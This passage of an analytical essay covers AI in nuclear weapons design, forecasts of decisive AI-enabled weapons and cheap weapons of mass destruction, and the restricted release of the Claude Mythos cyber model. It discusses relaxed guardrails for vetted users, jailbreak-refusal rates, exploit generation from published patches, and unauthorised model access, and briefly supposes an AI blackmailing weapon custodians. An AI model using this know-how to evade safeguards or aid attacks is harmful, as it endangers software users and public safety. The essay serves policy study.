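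According to Mello's notes, NNSA is aiming for three years of development and two more years until a new weapon is ready for use. To reach five years in the example, testing and production would have to run about 1.6 times faster. That is less far-fetched than a fourfold gain, but most of the speedup would have to come from outside the design office.

Testing will be hard to shorten safely. At a public OpenAI event in June 2026, the directors of Los Alamos and Livermore discussed their use of AI. One of them said that AI had not fundamentally changed the need to check simulations against reality, according to the transcript in OpenAI's *Building the Future of AI* (2026). That director thought such checks might matter even more now, because people understand so little about how AI models reach their conclusions. But a better simulation could reduce the number of physical tests engineers need,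 which the formula doesn't account for.

Production is a larger obstacle. Wallin says that the United States invested less in its weapons factories after the Cold War and that new capacity is still coming online. Los Alamos made only one plutonium core, or pit, in 2025, according to the Study Group, although the law required 30 in 2026. Under a February 2026 memo, the laboratory must nevertheless reach 60 a year by the end of 2028, according to Arms Control Today's *NNSA Charts Buildup as Delays Mount*. AI may help with some production tasks, such as finding faulty parts or planning the work.

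Officials are also saving time in ways that have little to do with AI. According to Mello's notes, the B61-13 bomb entered production early partly because NNSA skipped flight tests it had previously required, on the grounds that the bomb closely resembles an existing one. The agency is loosening safety and construction rules as well. If American warheads start to arrive sooner, outsiders will struggle to tell whether the cause was AI, money or weaker rules.

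Design could become a larger share of the work if NNSA makes weapons in small numbers. According to Mello's notes, it is considering batches of tens instead of hundreds. If design took up half of a ten-year programme, making design 20 times faster would cut the total to just over five years. Faster design could therefore shorten a programme for specialised weapons more than one to replace a large part of the arsenal, though even a small batch needs pits, tests and certification.

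### Williams's "capabilities race"

Brandon Williams, the head of NNSA, focuses his argument on small numbers of specialised weapons. In *This Is Not Your Father's Nuclear Flight Test Vehicle*, Williams (2026) calls for "prompt, precise, and proportional weapons" beyond those the government already plans to build. He says the United States is in a "capabilities race" centred on advanced science and manufacturing, and denies that it is in an arms race with Russia or China.

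The argument relies on deterrence. A rival might develop a new kind of nuclear weapon, hoping for an advantage that would last years. If the United States could quickly field a weapon tailored to counter it, the advantage would be brief and the rival would have less reason to start. Aires Tide matters to Williams because its combination of AI and 3D printing might one day produce such a weapon. In June he compared the project to the Manhattan Project, the wartime programme that built the first atomic bombs, according to Fox News' *Trump admin unveils 11-foot-tall, AI-designed nuclear test flight vehicle* (2026).

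Williams also responds to two fears about using AI in nuclear weapons work. The first is that AI might decide to use the weapons, to which he replies that this decision belongs to the President alone. The second is that anyone might use AI to design a bomb. He replies that the laboratories licensed a commercial model with guardrails "specially configured for national security use cases". They run it on classified computers with no outside connection, so only the US government can see the outputs.

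He does not explain what the special guardrails allow. A public model's refusals would probably block some legitimate work at a weapons laboratory, so the configuration presumably relaxes them. Because the computers are isolated, OpenAI cannot monitor use as it can on its public service, which leaves the laboratories to detect misuse by their own staff. This arrangement seems reasonable for people who already have security clearances and access to weapons data. It also stops outsiders from asking the same model for the answers.

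CSIS's *A Security Perspective on U.S. National Labs' AI Partnerships* describes a different security problem created by the partnership. Much of the work around the classified systems takes place on less protected networks, where a foreign state might try to steal commercial AI secrets. American officials could mistake such a theft for spying on nuclear weapons and respond more forcefully than they otherwise would. The prospect of that response might deter some thieves, but the potential for such a mistake adds a way for a crisis to start by accident.

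Williams's argument about deterrence has some logic. A state that can build quickly might keep fewer weapons in reserve, because it could make more when it needed them. But rivals have to believe it can build quickly, and Aires Tide is limited evidence of that. Russian and Chinese weapons scientists can do the calculation in the table themselves, and they know they can learn little from a printed test vehicle about how fast the United States can make plutonium parts. Progress at the factories would probably impress them more.

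### The arms-control reply

Critics say the United States is building more than the ability to respond. In *U.S. Moves to Speed Nuclear Design, Weapon Production*, published in the Arms Control Association's magazine, Liang (2026) writes that NNSA's 2027 budget request contains signs of three new weapon designs, one of which is probably a bomb for destroying deeply buried targets. The request would also raise spending on a programme for rapid and advanced capabilities from $305 million to $499 million. Early design work does not commit the government to production, but rivals will probably make their own plans before it decides whether to produce the weapons.

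Williams's agency has also described its aims in terms that are hard to reconcile with his. According to Mello's notes, NNSA anticipates "two decades" of arms racing. The Los Alamos Study Group also obtained a leaked plan from February 2026 subtitled "Enhancing American Nuclear Dominance". Mello is a committed opponent of the programme, and he warns readers of his notes to check the exact quotations. The plan's subtitle is firmer evidence, and a Chinese official who read it would have little reason to expect that the United States merely wanted to respond to others.

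Mello replies in a statement by the Los Alamos Study Group that nuclear weapons do not give the United States dominance and that delivering them faster will not enhance it. He also doubts that NNSA's factories can do everything the plan requires. If he is right about the factories, Washington could provoke its rivals by announcing a rapid-response arsenal years before it has one.

The wider objection, which follows from Jervis's account of the security dilemma, is that Russia and China could use Williams's argument to justify their own fast weapons programmes, and each side would see the other's as a threat. Speed is also harder to limit by treaty than weapons are. Inspectors can count missiles and bombers, but they cannot easily measure how quickly a laboratory could design a new warhead, especially when the work is done on classified computers. New START, the last treaty limiting American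 and Russian long-range nuclear forces, expired in February 2026.

The American restraint that arms-control advocates want would not necessarily stop a rival that had already decided to build new weapons, and Williams is right that being unable to respond could be dangerous. But his distinction between two kinds of race would be more convincing if the United States developed the ability to build new weapons quickly and did not build them until a rival did so first. The budget request and the leaked plan suggest that it will not wait that long.

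The laboratory directors acknowledged part of the difficulty at the OpenAI event. One said that AI would make foreign weapons research harder to detect, because scientists could skip some of the steps that intelligence agencies watch for. Like Generous and colleagues, the director concluded that the United States should push its own use of AI as hard as possible. A speaker at the event also said that impressive scientific achievements have "tremendous deterrent value" even when the laboratories do not discuss "the really scary things" they are doing, because people can "connect the dots".

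Webster told the January conference that American modernisation "has to be sensitive to how the rest of the world will react". Yet Beijing can tell from the display in Washington that American weapons designers are using AI, while the classified network keeps it from seeing how far they have got.

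## Forecasts of decisive new weapons, and the argument that AI will make weapons cheap

Aires Tide is a familiar kind of object that engineers made faster with AI's help, but the greatest hopes and fears concern weapons that nobody has built. Some forecasters expect AI to give one state a weapon that no rival can withstand. Others expect it to make weapons of mass destruction cheap enough for many governments and small groups to obtain.

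### RAND's "wonder weapons"

In *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems*, Jim Mitre of RAND warned a US Senate subcommittee about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that equals or surpasses people at a wide range of mental work (Mitre, 2025). The first of the five problems is the sudden appearance of a "decisive wonder weapon" that greatly favours whichever state gets it first. The testimony draws on a paper Mitre wrote with his RAND colleague Joel Predd.

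Mitre's example is a "splendid first cyber strike", adapted from a Cold War term for a nuclear attack that leaves the other side unable to strike back. In Mitre's version, AI is so good at finding weaknesses in enemy networks that one attack completely disables the enemy's ability to retaliate in cyberspace. Mitre expected such a weapon to upset the military balance in important regions and speed up the technological race. It could do both without cancelling anyone's nuclear deterrent, because a country that could no longer retaliate in cyberspace would still have its missiles.

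*International Security and Artificial General Intelligence*, from Perry World House, a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania, gives other common examples, such as AI that reveals where an adversary keeps its nuclear weapons, though it says nobody can predict exactly what a wonder weapon would look like. There is no public evidence that one exists. Generous and colleagues wrote in November 2025 that, as far as they knew, AI had not led to any breakthrough that could undermine American military superiority.

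A forecast of a decisive new weapon is hard to rebut when it doesn't describe the weapon. The political scientist James Fearon addresses this problem in a chapter of Kreps, Brundage and colleagues' *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025). If AI could do anything that physics allows, Fearon writes, there would be endless threats and no way to protect against them. He therefore looks for things that even a superintelligence, an AI far beyond human ability, could not do. For example, it could not foresee a line of attack that a general chose by tossing a coin in private, or be sure how an untested operation with thousands of steps would turn out. People would also still have to build factories and retrain armies to use its ideas, however good they were.

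### The test against a nuclear-armed rival

A wonder weapon would have to provide a decisive strategic advantage. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) defines this, following the philosopher Nick Bostrom, as a technological or other advantage big enough for "complete world domination". *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) uses the term "dominance doctrine" for the belief that the first state with sufficiently advanced AI will gain such an advantage.

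Pimpale, in *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*, gives a more exact condition for a world with nuclear weapons. A state must be able to disable all its rivals' nuclear arsenals at once, so that any surviving forces cannot inflict unacceptable damage in return. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* sets a stricter condition, that the attacker must overcome the strongest deterrent its rivals could build, which may be much better than their current one.

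Wealth alone does not pass this test. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice organisation, the analysts Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani point out that the United States is 15 times wealthier than Russia and still cannot impose its will there. Fearon makes the same point about North Korea, which has a tiny economy but is quite secure against invasion. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) uses the term "subnuclear dominance" for weapons that would let a state subdue its adversaries while leaving nuclear deterrence intact. Mitre's cyber strike belongs in that group.

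*An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (Pimpale, 2026) makes the most detailed case that AI could pass the full test by the mid-2030s. The attacker would have to prevent the rival from launching its missiles in immediate response to sensor warnings of the attack. It would also have to destroy the rival's submarines, mobile launchers and silos, and shoot down any missiles that survived. The attacker's leaders would have to be willing to break the taboo on using nuclear weapons.

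Small chances of failure add up quickly in such an attack. If the attacker has a 99% chance of sinking each of ten submarines, and the outcomes are independent, the chance of sinking all ten is 0.99^10, or about 90%. That leaves a one-in-ten chance that at least one survives to fire. With 200 targets of all kinds at the same odds, the chance of destroying every one falls to 13%. To have a 90% chance of destroying all 200, the attacker would need a 99.95% chance against each target, a figure that nobody could establish without being able to rehearse the attack.

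### A disabling cyber attack

AI would help here by finding flaws in an enemy's software and exploiting them faster than people can repair them. Some models, including Anthropic's Claude Mythos, are already good at finding flaws. But the attacker also needs access, and nuclear weapons systems are already largely cut off from outside networks. Fearon argues that states can isolate these systems more thoroughly and protect their radio messages with printed tables of random codes. Even a successful attack would disrupt communications only temporarily, so the attacker would have to destroy the weapons or overthrow the government before the rival recovered.

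Pimpale also doubts that anyone could hack a launch-on-warning system outright, but suggests that AI could find flaws that an attacker could use to confuse or delay it. On both accounts, a cyber attack could help a first strike but not replace one. Fearon has no answer to an AI that could brainwash or blackmail the people in charge of the weapons, and adds that if such an AI existed, nuclear security might not be among the world's five worst problems.

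### Missile defence that works at scale

A shield against a large nuclear arsenal has so far been too expensive. Pimpale explains this with the cost-exchange ratio, which is how much the defender must spend to counter each dollar the attacker spends. If a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor that stops it costs $10 million, the defender spends ten times as much as the attacker. If the interceptor cost $100,000, the defender would spend a tenth as much and could afford to keep building. AI would lower the cost by doing most of the design, paperwork and testing analysis that makes such hardware expensive. The shield would consist of tens of thousands of interceptors in orbit, an idea from the 1980s that the United States abandoned because of its cost and is now pursuing again with Golden Dome.

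The illustration requires costs to fall a hundredfold, but Pimpale forecasts only a tenfold fall, which would bring the interceptor down to $1 million, the same price as the missile.

Even a tenfold fall in cost is doubtful on the article's evidence, which comes from the financial accounts of two rocket companies. Research and development makes up 28% to 48% of their spending, and administration and sales another 21% to 22%. If AI did all of that work for free, the other 31% to 51% would remain, so the total would fall by a factor of between two and three. For a tenfold fall, the cost of making the rockets would also have to fall three- to fivefold. Some of that cost could fall, because it includes engineers' time and expensive components. For example, a device that satellites use to find their orientation can cost over $100,000 but contain only a few thousand dollars' worth of parts. However,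 the price is high largely because suppliers make so few. A programme that built tens of thousands of interceptors would already spread design costs over many units, so AI would have less to save on each one.

Fearon thinks a near-perfect missile shield is even less likely than a successful first strike. Nobody could test the shield at full scale, and the other side could add decoys or missiles that change course unpredictably, or deliver nuclear weapons by other means. Concern about American missile defence appears to have contributed to Russia's development of Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo that no missile shield would stop.

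A leaky shield could still help an attacker that had already destroyed most of its rival's missiles on the ground. If a strike destroyed 95% of 400 missiles, 20 would survive, and a shield that stopped 90% of those would let two through. This is the best part of Pimpale's case, because the attacker needs neither a perfect strike nor a perfect shield. But two missiles could destroy two cities, and the attacker could not know in advance that so few would get through.

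### Sensing that finds submarines and mobile launchers

Submarines are the hardest part of an arsenal to destroy because they are hard to find. AI could help an attacker find them by combining data from many sensors and by steering underwater drones without human control. The attacker would also need many satellites. According to Pimpale, radar satellites can sometimes detect the wake of a moving submarine, and lasers could find a stationary one in clear weather. Either method would show the submarine's position only temporarily, so drones would have to follow it. The radar satellites could also be used to find mobile launchers, which Russia and China use but the United States, Britain and France do not.

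Fearon replies that the other side can add decoys until the search becomes unmanageable. The chapter cites the RAND researcher Edward Geist, who argues that it may be impossible for any computer to combine the sensor data accurately enough for a disarming strike. If submarines did become easy to find in the oceans, states could move some missile submarines into large lakes, such as Superior or Baikal, where an enemy's submarine hunters could not reach them.

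Weapons scientists have reached a similar conclusion, although they are more alarmed about AI. Generous and colleagues say the United States has developed many options that it chose not to deploy and that don't share the weaknesses of its present deterrent. They think constant innovation could probably always preserve the ability to retaliate, at the risk of a destabilising arms race.

This reply is weakest on timing, because a new submarine takes about a decade to build. Pimpale fears that a state with much better AI would build its satellites and interceptors before a rival could respond. But the attacker would have to manufacture everything and launch it into orbit, and rivals could watch this happen. The United States does not plan to launch the first satellite of its radar constellation until 2028. A disarming strike would therefore require an industrial lead so large that rivals could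 see it coming and still not match it. Such a strike seems possible against a small arsenal but unlikely against Russia's or China's for at least the next several years.

### Mass-produced autonomous drones

AI can let drones navigate without a pilot and can coordinate large numbers of them, but a state also needs factories, a supply of parts and an army that knows how to use the drones. ScienceBlog's *The next war will be won by whoever has the most expendable robots* describes a RAND analysis in which a swarm of 950 cheap drones defeats a smaller number of better ones. The analysis uses a mathematical model from the time of the First World War. In the best-known model of this kind, Lanchester's square law, a force's strength is its quality multiplied by the square of its numbers. A side with twice as many drones can therefore match an opponent whose drones are each four times as good. If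 that holds, a state with slightly weaker AI and more factories could win.

Drones have already changed conventional wars. Fearon notes that they helped Azerbaijan to conquer Nagorno-Karabakh and Ukraine to hold back Russia. He expects AI to favour defenders on land, since attackers expose themselves when they cross open ground. But drones do not make it safe to invade a country that can destroy the invader's cities. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum suggest that autonomous weapons might knock out a rival's command posts or nuclear weapons before it could react. Drones used this way would be part of a first strike and, like the rest of it, would have to reach nearly every target at once.

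### The danger of believing in a decisive weapon

These weapons could cause a war even if they did not work. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) reviews both sides of the debate and warns that even unjustified fears of a first strike could make states quick to fire in a crisis. Horowitz (2026) expects that the less confident nuclear-armed states are in their ability to retaliate, the more likely they are to adopt AI in ways that speed up escalation.

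Pimpale and Fearon agree on this point, though they disagree about whether AI could disarm a major power. Pimpale expects rivals to enlarge their arsenals and rely more on launch on warning before the attacker has finished building anything. Fearon thinks a planned attack is unlikely and worries more about mutual fear in a crisis. A government that says it is seeking dominance through AI therefore takes on much of the danger of a decisive weapon even if it never gets one.

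### Cheap weapons from cheap AI

*AI and Cheap Weapons* uses the phrase "proliferation by default" for the opposite danger, in which means of mass destruction spread widely because no one acts to stop them. The essay first argues that biological, chemical and cyber weapons are difficult to make mainly because they require expertise, which AI could supply. Nuclear weapons are different because enriching uranium is expensive even with expert advice. Later models might also design new weapons that are cheaper or more lethal than existing ones.

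A developer could create such a model without meaning to, because the skills involved are dual-use. The essay's main historical example is Aum Shinrikyo, a well-funded Japanese cult that failed to make working biological weapons because its members did not understand what they were handling.

A sequel, *How Powerful AIs Get Cheap*, argues that the AI itself will get cheaper too. Training the newest models is getting more expensive, but better algorithms and hardware make any given level of ability cheaper to reach. If that cost falls threefold each year, for example, a model that costs $1 billion to train today will cost about $4 million in five years (1,000 / 3^5 ≈ 4). Theft or a public release could spread the model sooner.

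The sequel compares AI with cryptography. In 1943 the US Navy paid $50,000 for each of its codebreaking machines, about $1 million in today's money. High costs helped the American government keep a near-monopoly on cryptography for more than thirty years. Academic researchers rediscovered some of its secret methods in the 1970s, ordinary computers became powerful enough to use them by the early 1990s, and the government's controls had collapsed by the end of the century. The spread of cryptography did little harm because codes mainly protect people. The sequel warns that AI may spread in the same way with much worse results.

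Its timetable is based on a 2023 estimate that an AI able to match human scientific reasoning might need ten billion times the computing power used to train GPT-4. On that basis, a leading company could afford one by the early 2030s, and the cost would fall to a few million dollars by about 2040. The estimate looks too high for some fields, because far smaller models have begun to make discoveries in mathematics.

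The argument is weaker for the steps that come after AI gives its advice. In the Active Site trial, some of the novices who had a workable plan still failed in the laboratory, and most of the specialists whom Bajema and Zarka surveyed expect AI to help people who already have skills and equipment. Cheaper AI also does not lower the price of a laboratory. Still, Fearon, who doubts that AI will produce decisive weapons, expects the spread of weapons of mass destruction to individuals and small groups to be one of AI's worst effects on security. Fearon argues that if AI let anyone make a deadly and highly infectious disease, more than one of the world's eight billion people would try.

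### Get ahead, or keep the models closed?

People who expect a decisive weapon have a reason to build the strongest AI first, whatever it takes, though people also dispute whether such a race makes sense even for the likely winner. Expecting cheap weapons is instead a reason to keep capable models closed. *AI and Cheap Weapons* recommends that governments act now to screen models before release, control exports and improve security at AI companies, because nobody can recall a model once its weights are public.

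Under both policies, a state guards its own models. But a state worried about terrorists also needs its rivals to guard theirs, while one seeking a decisive advantage must keep those rivals weak. In a reply to a reader, the sequel's author expects the United States and China to cooperate on guarding models, as Washington and Moscow did to limit the spread of nuclear weapons.

The forecasts also conflict on how long a lead in AI will last. A decisive advantage lasts only while rivals lack comparable AI, so if powerful AI becomes cheap within a few years, the leader has only those years to turn its advantage into weapons.

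### A rival a few months behind

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that AI becomes decisive at any single step. If AI capability advanced through numbered levels, they argue, level 30 might give a state complete superiority over a rival at level 15, but not over one at level 29. They also cite historical research by Jeffrey Ding and Allan Dafoe suggesting that new general-purpose technologies rarely bring quick military dominance, and that strength depends mainly on having large numbers of the most important weapons. Mitre partly agrees, telling the senators that adopting a technology has historically mattered more than inventing it first.

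A large lead in AI may also be hard to keep. Rivals can train their own models on a better model's answers, or steal its weights. On a five-level security scale, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum put AI companies at level two or three in 2025, but stopping theft by the most capable states requires level five.

Supporters of the dominance doctrine reply that AI will speed up AI research, so that a small lead grows until nobody can catch up. Generous and colleagues, who do not hold that doctrine, also think that a lead of several months could give one side a massive strategic advantage. A lead matters more when research moves faster. Rendall and colleagues quote a forecast of a century of technological progress in a decade, which is ten times the normal speed. At that rate, a six-month lead would equal five years of ordinary research.

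Better designs still have to be manufactured. Suppose a new weapon takes five years to produce in the necessary numbers, and a rival reaches the same design six months after the leader. If factories work at their normal speed, the rival will be nine-tenths of the way through production when the leader finishes. If AI also makes factories ten times faster, production takes six months, and the leader completes its whole force as the rival starts production. The objection that the outcome depends on the number of weapons is strong as long as production stays slow, but it fails if AI speeds up factories as much as research.

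So far AI has sped up research much more than manufacturing. Pimpale cites OpenAI's discoveries in mathematics and physics, and Rendall and colleagues cite the crucial role that coding agents now play in building AI. This progress makes it riskier to assume that a lead of a few months is unimportant. But weapons, unlike mathematics and software, need factories. Even Aires Tide, a small test vehicle, took about seven and a half months to reach a flight test. The evidence from 2026 fits the example with slow factories better than the one with fast factories.

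Continuous progress is less reassuring when the concern is cheap weapons. If rivals are only months behind the leading developer, dangerous abilities will soon reach models that anyone can download. A large arsenal also does not protect a country from a group that needs only one weapon.

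## Claude Mythos: restricting a model that finds software flaws

Most of the weapons in these forecasts would need factories or laboratories, but a cyberattack needs neither. On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that could find unknown flaws in software and write programs to exploit them. The company said it did not plan to release the model to the public. Instead, it gave access to selected organisations so that they could repair their software before attackers had a similar model (Anthropic, *Project Glasswing*, 2026).

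### The same work for attack and defence

A vulnerability is a flaw in a program that lets an outsider do something its makers never intended, such as read private files. An exploit is code that takes advantage of the flaw. Attackers and defenders search for vulnerabilities in the same way and differ only in whether they then use the flaw or report it. Defenders sometimes write exploits too, to prove that a flaw is real or to check that a repair works.

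This makes cybersecurity the clearest case of dual use. A laboratory that learns how to make a dangerous virus does not also get a vaccine, but a company that learns of a flaw in its own software can usually fix it. Once users have installed the fix, attackers can no longer use the flaw against them. Restricting the model gives defenders time to find and repair the flaws it can find, so the restriction only has to last until they have done so.

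The ability to find software flaws is also hard to separate from ordinary programming skill. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a general-purpose language model, and Anthropic attributes the model's skill in security to its general strength in coding and reasoning. Other companies that train models to program better will probably also make them better at attacking software.

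### What the tests found

By the launch, the model had found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had gone undetected for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system with a reputation for security. Another was in a line of code in the video software FFmpeg that automated tests had run five million times without catching the flaw.

Anthropic's researchers were more worried that the model could develop exploits. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) calls this ability one of the main reasons for restricting the model. The researchers were most concerned that it could combine several weaknesses into a complete attack.

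Outside tests mostly support Anthropic's claims about the model. It is reasonable to ask whether the company exaggerated, because calling a product too dangerous to sell is also good publicity. The research group Epoch AI gathered about fifteen cyber benchmarks and concluded that the model was a major advance in writing exploits. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, from the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI), reports a step up over earlier models. But the same tests found that the model could not reliably attack well-defended networks on its own, according to Help Net Security's *Testing reveals Claude Mythos’s offensive capabilities and limits*.

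None of this shows what Anthropic's motives were, but the flaws were real. Mozilla found and fixed 271 of them in one version of its Firefox browser while testing Mythos Preview, more than ten times as many as it had found with Anthropic's next-best model two versions earlier.

### Two ways of choosing the users

Eleven organisations joined Anthropic at the launch, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, the bank JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 others that build or maintain critical software also got access. Anthropic promised up to $100 million of free use and gave $4 million to open-source security groups. On 2 June it added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, including suppliers of power, water and health care, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). Each had to meet the company's security requirements before getting access.

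Anthropic's next release had one model for the public and a less restricted one for vetted users. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) reports that Anthropic launched Fable 5 that month with filters strict enough to block some legitimate security work, and planned a formal programme to decide who could use the less restricted model, Mythos 5. A US export directive interrupted access to both models in June. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* explains that in August the company widened access again and offered $35 million in credits to groups that help secure open-source software.

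Since 6 October, security professionals on any paid plan have been able to apply for one of three levels of access to Anthropic's leading models, including the newer Mythos 5.1, according to the company's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026). Access to models of this class went from about 50 invited organisations to open applications in six months.

OpenAI sold its general model to everyone and relaxed the safeguards for users it had verified. OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) describes three levels of access. Ordinary users of GPT-5.5 got the standard safeguards, verified defenders got fewer refusals, and a smaller group could preview a version trained to be more permissive.

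In August OpenAI reorganised the scheme into two tiers, Daybreak Blue and Daybreak Red (*Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows*, 2026). On an internal test of advanced security requests, the standard model completed 1.5%, or 2.0% with Blue access, which removes the outer filters. The specialised model in the Red tier completed 95.0%. Most of the restriction on such requests therefore comes from the model's training, and anyone who obtained a Red account would escape it. OpenAI checks users' identities, monitors their work, makes them attest that their work is lawful and requires individuals to use hardware security keys.

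OpenAI's next model, Astra, was the first that the company rated "Critical" for cyber capability. The company delayed parts of its development and release to strengthen the safeguards, then offered the advanced cyber functions to a small group of testers before others, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026). In tests, Astra refused 91.5% of prompts designed to trick it into forbidden cyber work, compared with 59% for its predecessor. OpenAI relies on separate filters and monitoring to catch the requests that Astra fails to refuse.

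OpenAI's approach lets the public use a strong model for harmless work, but it relies on filters from the first day. It also limited how much Anthropic could protect the public by restricting Mythos. GPT-5.5 went on sale about two weeks after the Mythos announcement, and AISI counts both models among the largest jumps in cyber ability it has seen, so the public's protection then depended partly on the quality of OpenAI's safeguards.

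### Can defenders repair the flaws in time?

Defenders have to find a flaw, confirm it, report it to the program's maintainers, write a fix and get users to install it. AI has made the first step much faster. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing: An initial update* (2026), published on 22 May, reports that about 50 partners found more than ten thousand serious flaws in roughly a month, and that checking, reporting and fixing them now limits progress.

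The most detailed figures are for open-source software, which anyone can read and reuse and which volunteers often maintain. Anthropic scanned more than 1,000 projects, and the model rated 6,202 of the flaws it found as serious. Human experts, mostly from outside security firms, checked 1,752 of these and found that 90.6% were real and 62.4% were both real and serious. If the second rate holds for the full list, it contains almost 3,900 serious flaws. By the date of the update, Anthropic had reported about 530 to maintainers, who had fixed 75. Many of the reports were recent, and some fixes may not have been counted, but some maintainers had asked Anthropic to slow down because they could not keep up.

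By a rough calculation, defenders had a tight schedule. Suppose they have 180 to 210 days from the announcement on 7 April, based on the six-to-seven-month lag that Epoch AI found for open-weight models in October. Serious flaws found by Mythos Preview took two weeks to fix on average. By custom, the finder of a flaw gives the developer up to 90 days to fix it before publishing the details. If the fix comes early, the finder waits about 45 more days so that users can install it. The table assumes that users take those 45 days whether the fix took two weeks or 90 days.

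| | Quick fix | Slow fix |
|---|---|---|
| Writing the fix | 14 days | 90 days |
| Installing it | 45 days | 45 days |
| Total | 59 days | 135 days |
| Latest date to report the flaw, with a 180-day lead | 6 August | 22 May |
| Latest date to report the flaw, with a 210-day lead | 5 September | 21 June |

If fixes were slow and the lead was the shorter one, the last safe date for reporting a flaw was the day of Anthropic's update. By then the company had reported only about one in seven of the serious flaws it had probably found. If fixes were quick, the last safe date was in August or September. The real lead was slightly longer because scanning began some weeks before the announcement, but many users also take more than 45 days to update.

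Companies can fix flaws faster in code they own, because they do not have to persuade a volunteer to do it. In three weeks, customers of Anthropic's Claude Security tool fixed more than 2,100 flaws with a publicly available model.

Installing fixes is the harder problem, because attackers can use a published fix to locate the flaw. In Anthropic's tests, Mythos Preview built working exploits from 8 of 18 recent Firefox fixes. It also built 8 exploits from 21 Windows fixes, the slowest in under six hours, according to Axios' *Anthropic's Mythos can exploit new flaws in hours* (2026). Anthropic found that its public models could do some of this with their safeguards off. In October, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, had made exploits from Firefox fixes that were already public but had not yet reached users. The exploits cost roughly $1,000 each.

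A programme that produces thousands of fixes also produces thousands of such clues, so organisations that update slowly may be worse off for a while. A joint report by three security organisations, described by CyberScoop, says many organisations are "likely to be overwhelmed" in the near term. The 90-day custom is also under strain. The Decoder's *AI turns patches into working exploits in 30 minutes* says the custom assumes, among other things, that whoever finds a flaw is probably the only person who knows about it. That is much less likely when many people run similar models on the same code.

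Most cyberattacks use known flaws that the victims have not fixed. For a typical hospital or town council, the hunt for unknown flaws therefore distracts from basic security. Updates often need testing and a period offline, and finding more flaws does not give an IT department more time for either. Anthropic's own advice is fairly traditional: install fixes sooner, require a second proof of identity at login and keep good logs. Software makers still have reason to look for unknown flaws, because their customers cannot install a fix until one exists, and they can do this while those customers improve the basics.

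### Who is left out

Anthropic expects that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers will need the most advanced cyber tools, but in June it had about 200 partners. Axios reports that organisations had spent the previous two months lobbying for access. Control over access gave Anthropic, a private company, a great deal of influence over who could protect themselves.

The unequal access matters less than it might seem from those numbers, because a partner that repairs a browser or an operating system protects everyone who installs the update. Anthropic estimates that for most of the partners it added in June, a major attack on their software could affect more than 100 million people. These repairs don't protect programs an organisation wrote itself or bought from a small supplier. OpenAI's *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands* (2026) offers a partial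 solution by putting the models into products that smaller organisations already use from security companies.

Foreign governments may also doubt that the partners will use the model only to fix flaws. None of the eleven named launch partners is Chinese, and a partner could use the model to search Chinese software as easily as its own. Anthropic said at the launch that it was discussing the model's "offensive and defensive cyber capabilities" with American officials, and that the United States and its allies must keep a decisive lead in AI.

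### How long the lead lasts

Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives the estimate of six to seven months, based on GLM-5.3, the strongest open-weight model on its cyber index in October 2026. Earlier measurements are similar. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put the gap at four months on short tasks and seven on long simulated attacks, down from six to ten months for most of 2025. CAISI (2026), AISI's counterpart in the US government, found that GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, had cyber abilities similar to those of a Claude model from February.

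If the October lag also applied to Mythos Preview, an open-weight equivalent would appear between early October and early November 2026. But an average is a weak guide to any one model, and AISI cautions that its result does not predict whether open models will repeat the jumps that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April. In June, Anthropic forecast that many other companies would have comparable models within 6 to 12 months.

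Risky Business News' *Open Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* argues that it is already too late to keep these abilities from criminals. Restriction cannot last, because open-weight models are only six months behind, but six months is enough to repair a lot of software. After that, attackers will be able to target any remaining flaws with models that have almost no safeguards. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive cyber tasks in one evaluation, and users can remove any refusals an open model has.

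Developers of open models can lengthen the lead by delaying publication of their weights. Z.ai did this with GLM-5.3 because of the cybersecurity risk, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. This is modest but encouraging evidence that a Chinese company can see the same danger and act on it.

American companies have tried to build political support for caution about open models, which is clearly in their commercial interest. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) reports that critics, including Trump administration adviser David Sacks, warn of "regulatory capture", meaning rules that protect the largest companies from competitors. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, replies that a developer can't withdraw an open model or update its safeguards. Both points are true, and Amodei's holds regardless of Anthropic's commercial interest.

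Every new partner or contractor adds another way for outsiders to reach a restricted model. Theft of the model's weights could end the lead at once. Unauthorised use is less dangerous, but it has already happened. Arab News' *Anthropic’s Mythos model accessed by unauthorized users, Bloomberg News reports* (2026) describes a handful of people in a private online forum who gained access to Mythos Preview on the day of the announcement and used it regularly for the next two weeks. They reportedly did not use it for cybersecurity. Anthropic said it was investigating possible access through a contractor's systems.

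Distillation, in which a rival trains its own model on another model's answers, takes a very large number of questions. Limiting a model to vetted users makes distillation harder because the rival needs an approved account and the company can watch for suspicious volumes of questions. The measured lag already includes whatever rivals learned by copying publicly sold models, so rivals might trail a restricted model by somewhat longer, and the lag might shrink again as access widens.

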